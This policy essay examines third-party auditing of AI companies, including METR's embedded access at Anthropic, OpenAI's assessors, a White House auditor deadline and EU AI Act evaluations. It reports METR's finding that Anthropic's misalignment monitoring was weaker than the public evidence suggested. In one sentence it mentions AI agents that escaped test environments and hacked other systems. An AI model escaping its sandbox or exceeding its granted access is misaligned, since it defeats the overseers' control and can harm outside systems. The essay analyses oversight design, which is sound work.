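The next rounds of audits should provide more evidence about AI. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine, which gave OpenAI four months to prepare for the act's strictest duties, including independent audits (Gayed, 2026, *EU Tags ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox for Toughest DSA Tier*). The duties cover the protection of children and the spread of illegal content, so an auditor could examine how ChatGPT responds to a suicidal teenager, though OpenAI will choose and pay that auditor.

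### Evaluators inside AI companies

AI companies have also begun to give outside evaluators access voluntarily. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had given six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, nearly the same access as its own staff. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), OpenAI announced similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

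Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns xAI) have agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The European Commission has also had the power to evaluate general-purpose AI models itself since 2 August 2026.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who sets the scope | Who may publish | Does it cover content harms? |
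|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | METR's donors, if it keeps to its past policy of refusing payment for evaluations | Anthropic and METR, by agreement | METR, though Anthropic can require narrow redactions | Not METR's field, which is catastrophic risk |
| OpenAI's assessors | Unclear | OpenAI and each assessor, by agreement | The assessors, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays | Only if the agreed scope includes them |
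| White House commitment | The companies | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| European Union evaluations | The Commission | The Commission, within the AI Act | The Commission, except for trade secrets | Possibly |

On 20 October, METR published its first major test of the Anthropic arrangement's value, a review of one of the company's risk reports. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing unintended aims was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

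METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and thought because of them that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is good evidence for part of the verification-first view, because an outsider with access to confidential material reached a less flattering conclusion than the public could have, and was able to publish it. It is too early to tell whether Anthropic will change anything as a result.

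However, the review does not cover deepfakes, defamation or advice to suicidal teenagers. Catastrophic risks are a reasonable priority for a small organisation, but nothing METR has published about Anthropic would show a regulator how often the company's chatbot makes false accusations.

These arrangements also depend on the companies' goodwill. Seth and Sankarapu point out that companies have voluntarily given METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute access to models before release. X could replace a critical auditor even though the law required it to have one, so a company that gives access voluntarily can presumably withdraw it. Doing so would attract bad publicity, which may be enough to deter a company that wants a reputation for safety.

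The White House commitment is also voluntary. The companies must hire auditors by the end of December, but the minimum standards for their internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027. The first auditors will start work before they know what to measure the companies against, much as the first auditors did under the Digital Services Act. The commitment matters most for xAI. Nobody outside the company could check the January restrictions on Grok's app and website, but an auditor could do so if SpaceX asks.

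The European Commission's power under the AI Act is closest to the reformed system in Gujarat, because the Commission can appoint independent experts as evaluators and the company cannot dismiss them. The Commission can also demand access to a model, including its source code. It can restrict the model's sale in the Union and fine the provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026).

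The Commission can use these evaluations to check a provider's compliance or to investigate "systemic" risks, which the act defines broadly enough to include serious effects on public health or fundamental rights. Mass production of sexual deepfakes could qualify, but content harms do not seem to be the Commission's first priority. Bloomberg reported on 4 December, according to Reuters, that the Commission plans to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI, both of which have disclosed that AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems.

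### Whether an audit can do more harm than good

Critics worry that a bad audit is worse than none, because it persuades people to trust a system they would otherwise have doubted. The audits required by New York's law don't show that an employer's software is unbiased. They leave out age and disability, and an employer can publish a ratio that shows a large disparity between groups and still comply. Yet when the law took effect, Gerchick and colleagues note, news reports said that employers would have to prove that their software "isn't sexist or racist".

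Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim "fragile" if independent people cannot reproduce the check behind it, or if the claim is stronger than the evidence supports. New York's audits are fragile because employers publish only a summary, which is not enough for others to reproduce the audit. The risk audits under the Digital Services Act are also fragile, because evidence of a well-documented process does not show that the platform is safe.

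In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) say that evaluators should examine both the process and the results, since either alone gives an incomplete picture. An auditor who only read Photomill's risk policy could miss that its filter does not work, while one who only tested the filter might not learn that the company switches it off at weekends. Kim and colleagues also observe that most methods for evaluating AI lack evidence that they are usable or effective. They tried their own method on two systems and interviewed six experts, which they describe as early validation.

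In Gujarat, the reliability of a clean audit report depended heavily on how the audit was designed. In the usual system, about 83 per cent of readings in the audit reports were within the legal limit. If 29 per cent of all readings were falsely reported as within it, roughly a third of the clean readings were false. In the reformed system, about 68 per cent were within the limit and only about 6 per cent of all readings were falsely reported as such, so fewer than one in ten of the clean readings was false. These figures are rough because they combine two samples. The regulator could have relied fairly safely on a clean report only in the reformed system, although some of the same firms wrote reports in both.

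The objection that audits give false assurance is convincing when the company picks the auditor and nobody repeats the work, as is still the case in most mandatory audits of technology companies. It is a weak argument against auditing in general. Nobody has run a similar trial with AI companies, but an authority could copy much of the design by choosing auditors from an approved list, paying them from a levy on the industry, and having a second team repeat a random fifth of the tests. The auditors would also need a published failure limit of the kind Levy and Perl propose.

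This would suit the largest providers. Photomill could not afford even a basic audit, and a nudification site that hides its owner's name will not pay a levy. For small companies, unannounced inspections would be cheaper, and the companies would have no say in who carried them out.
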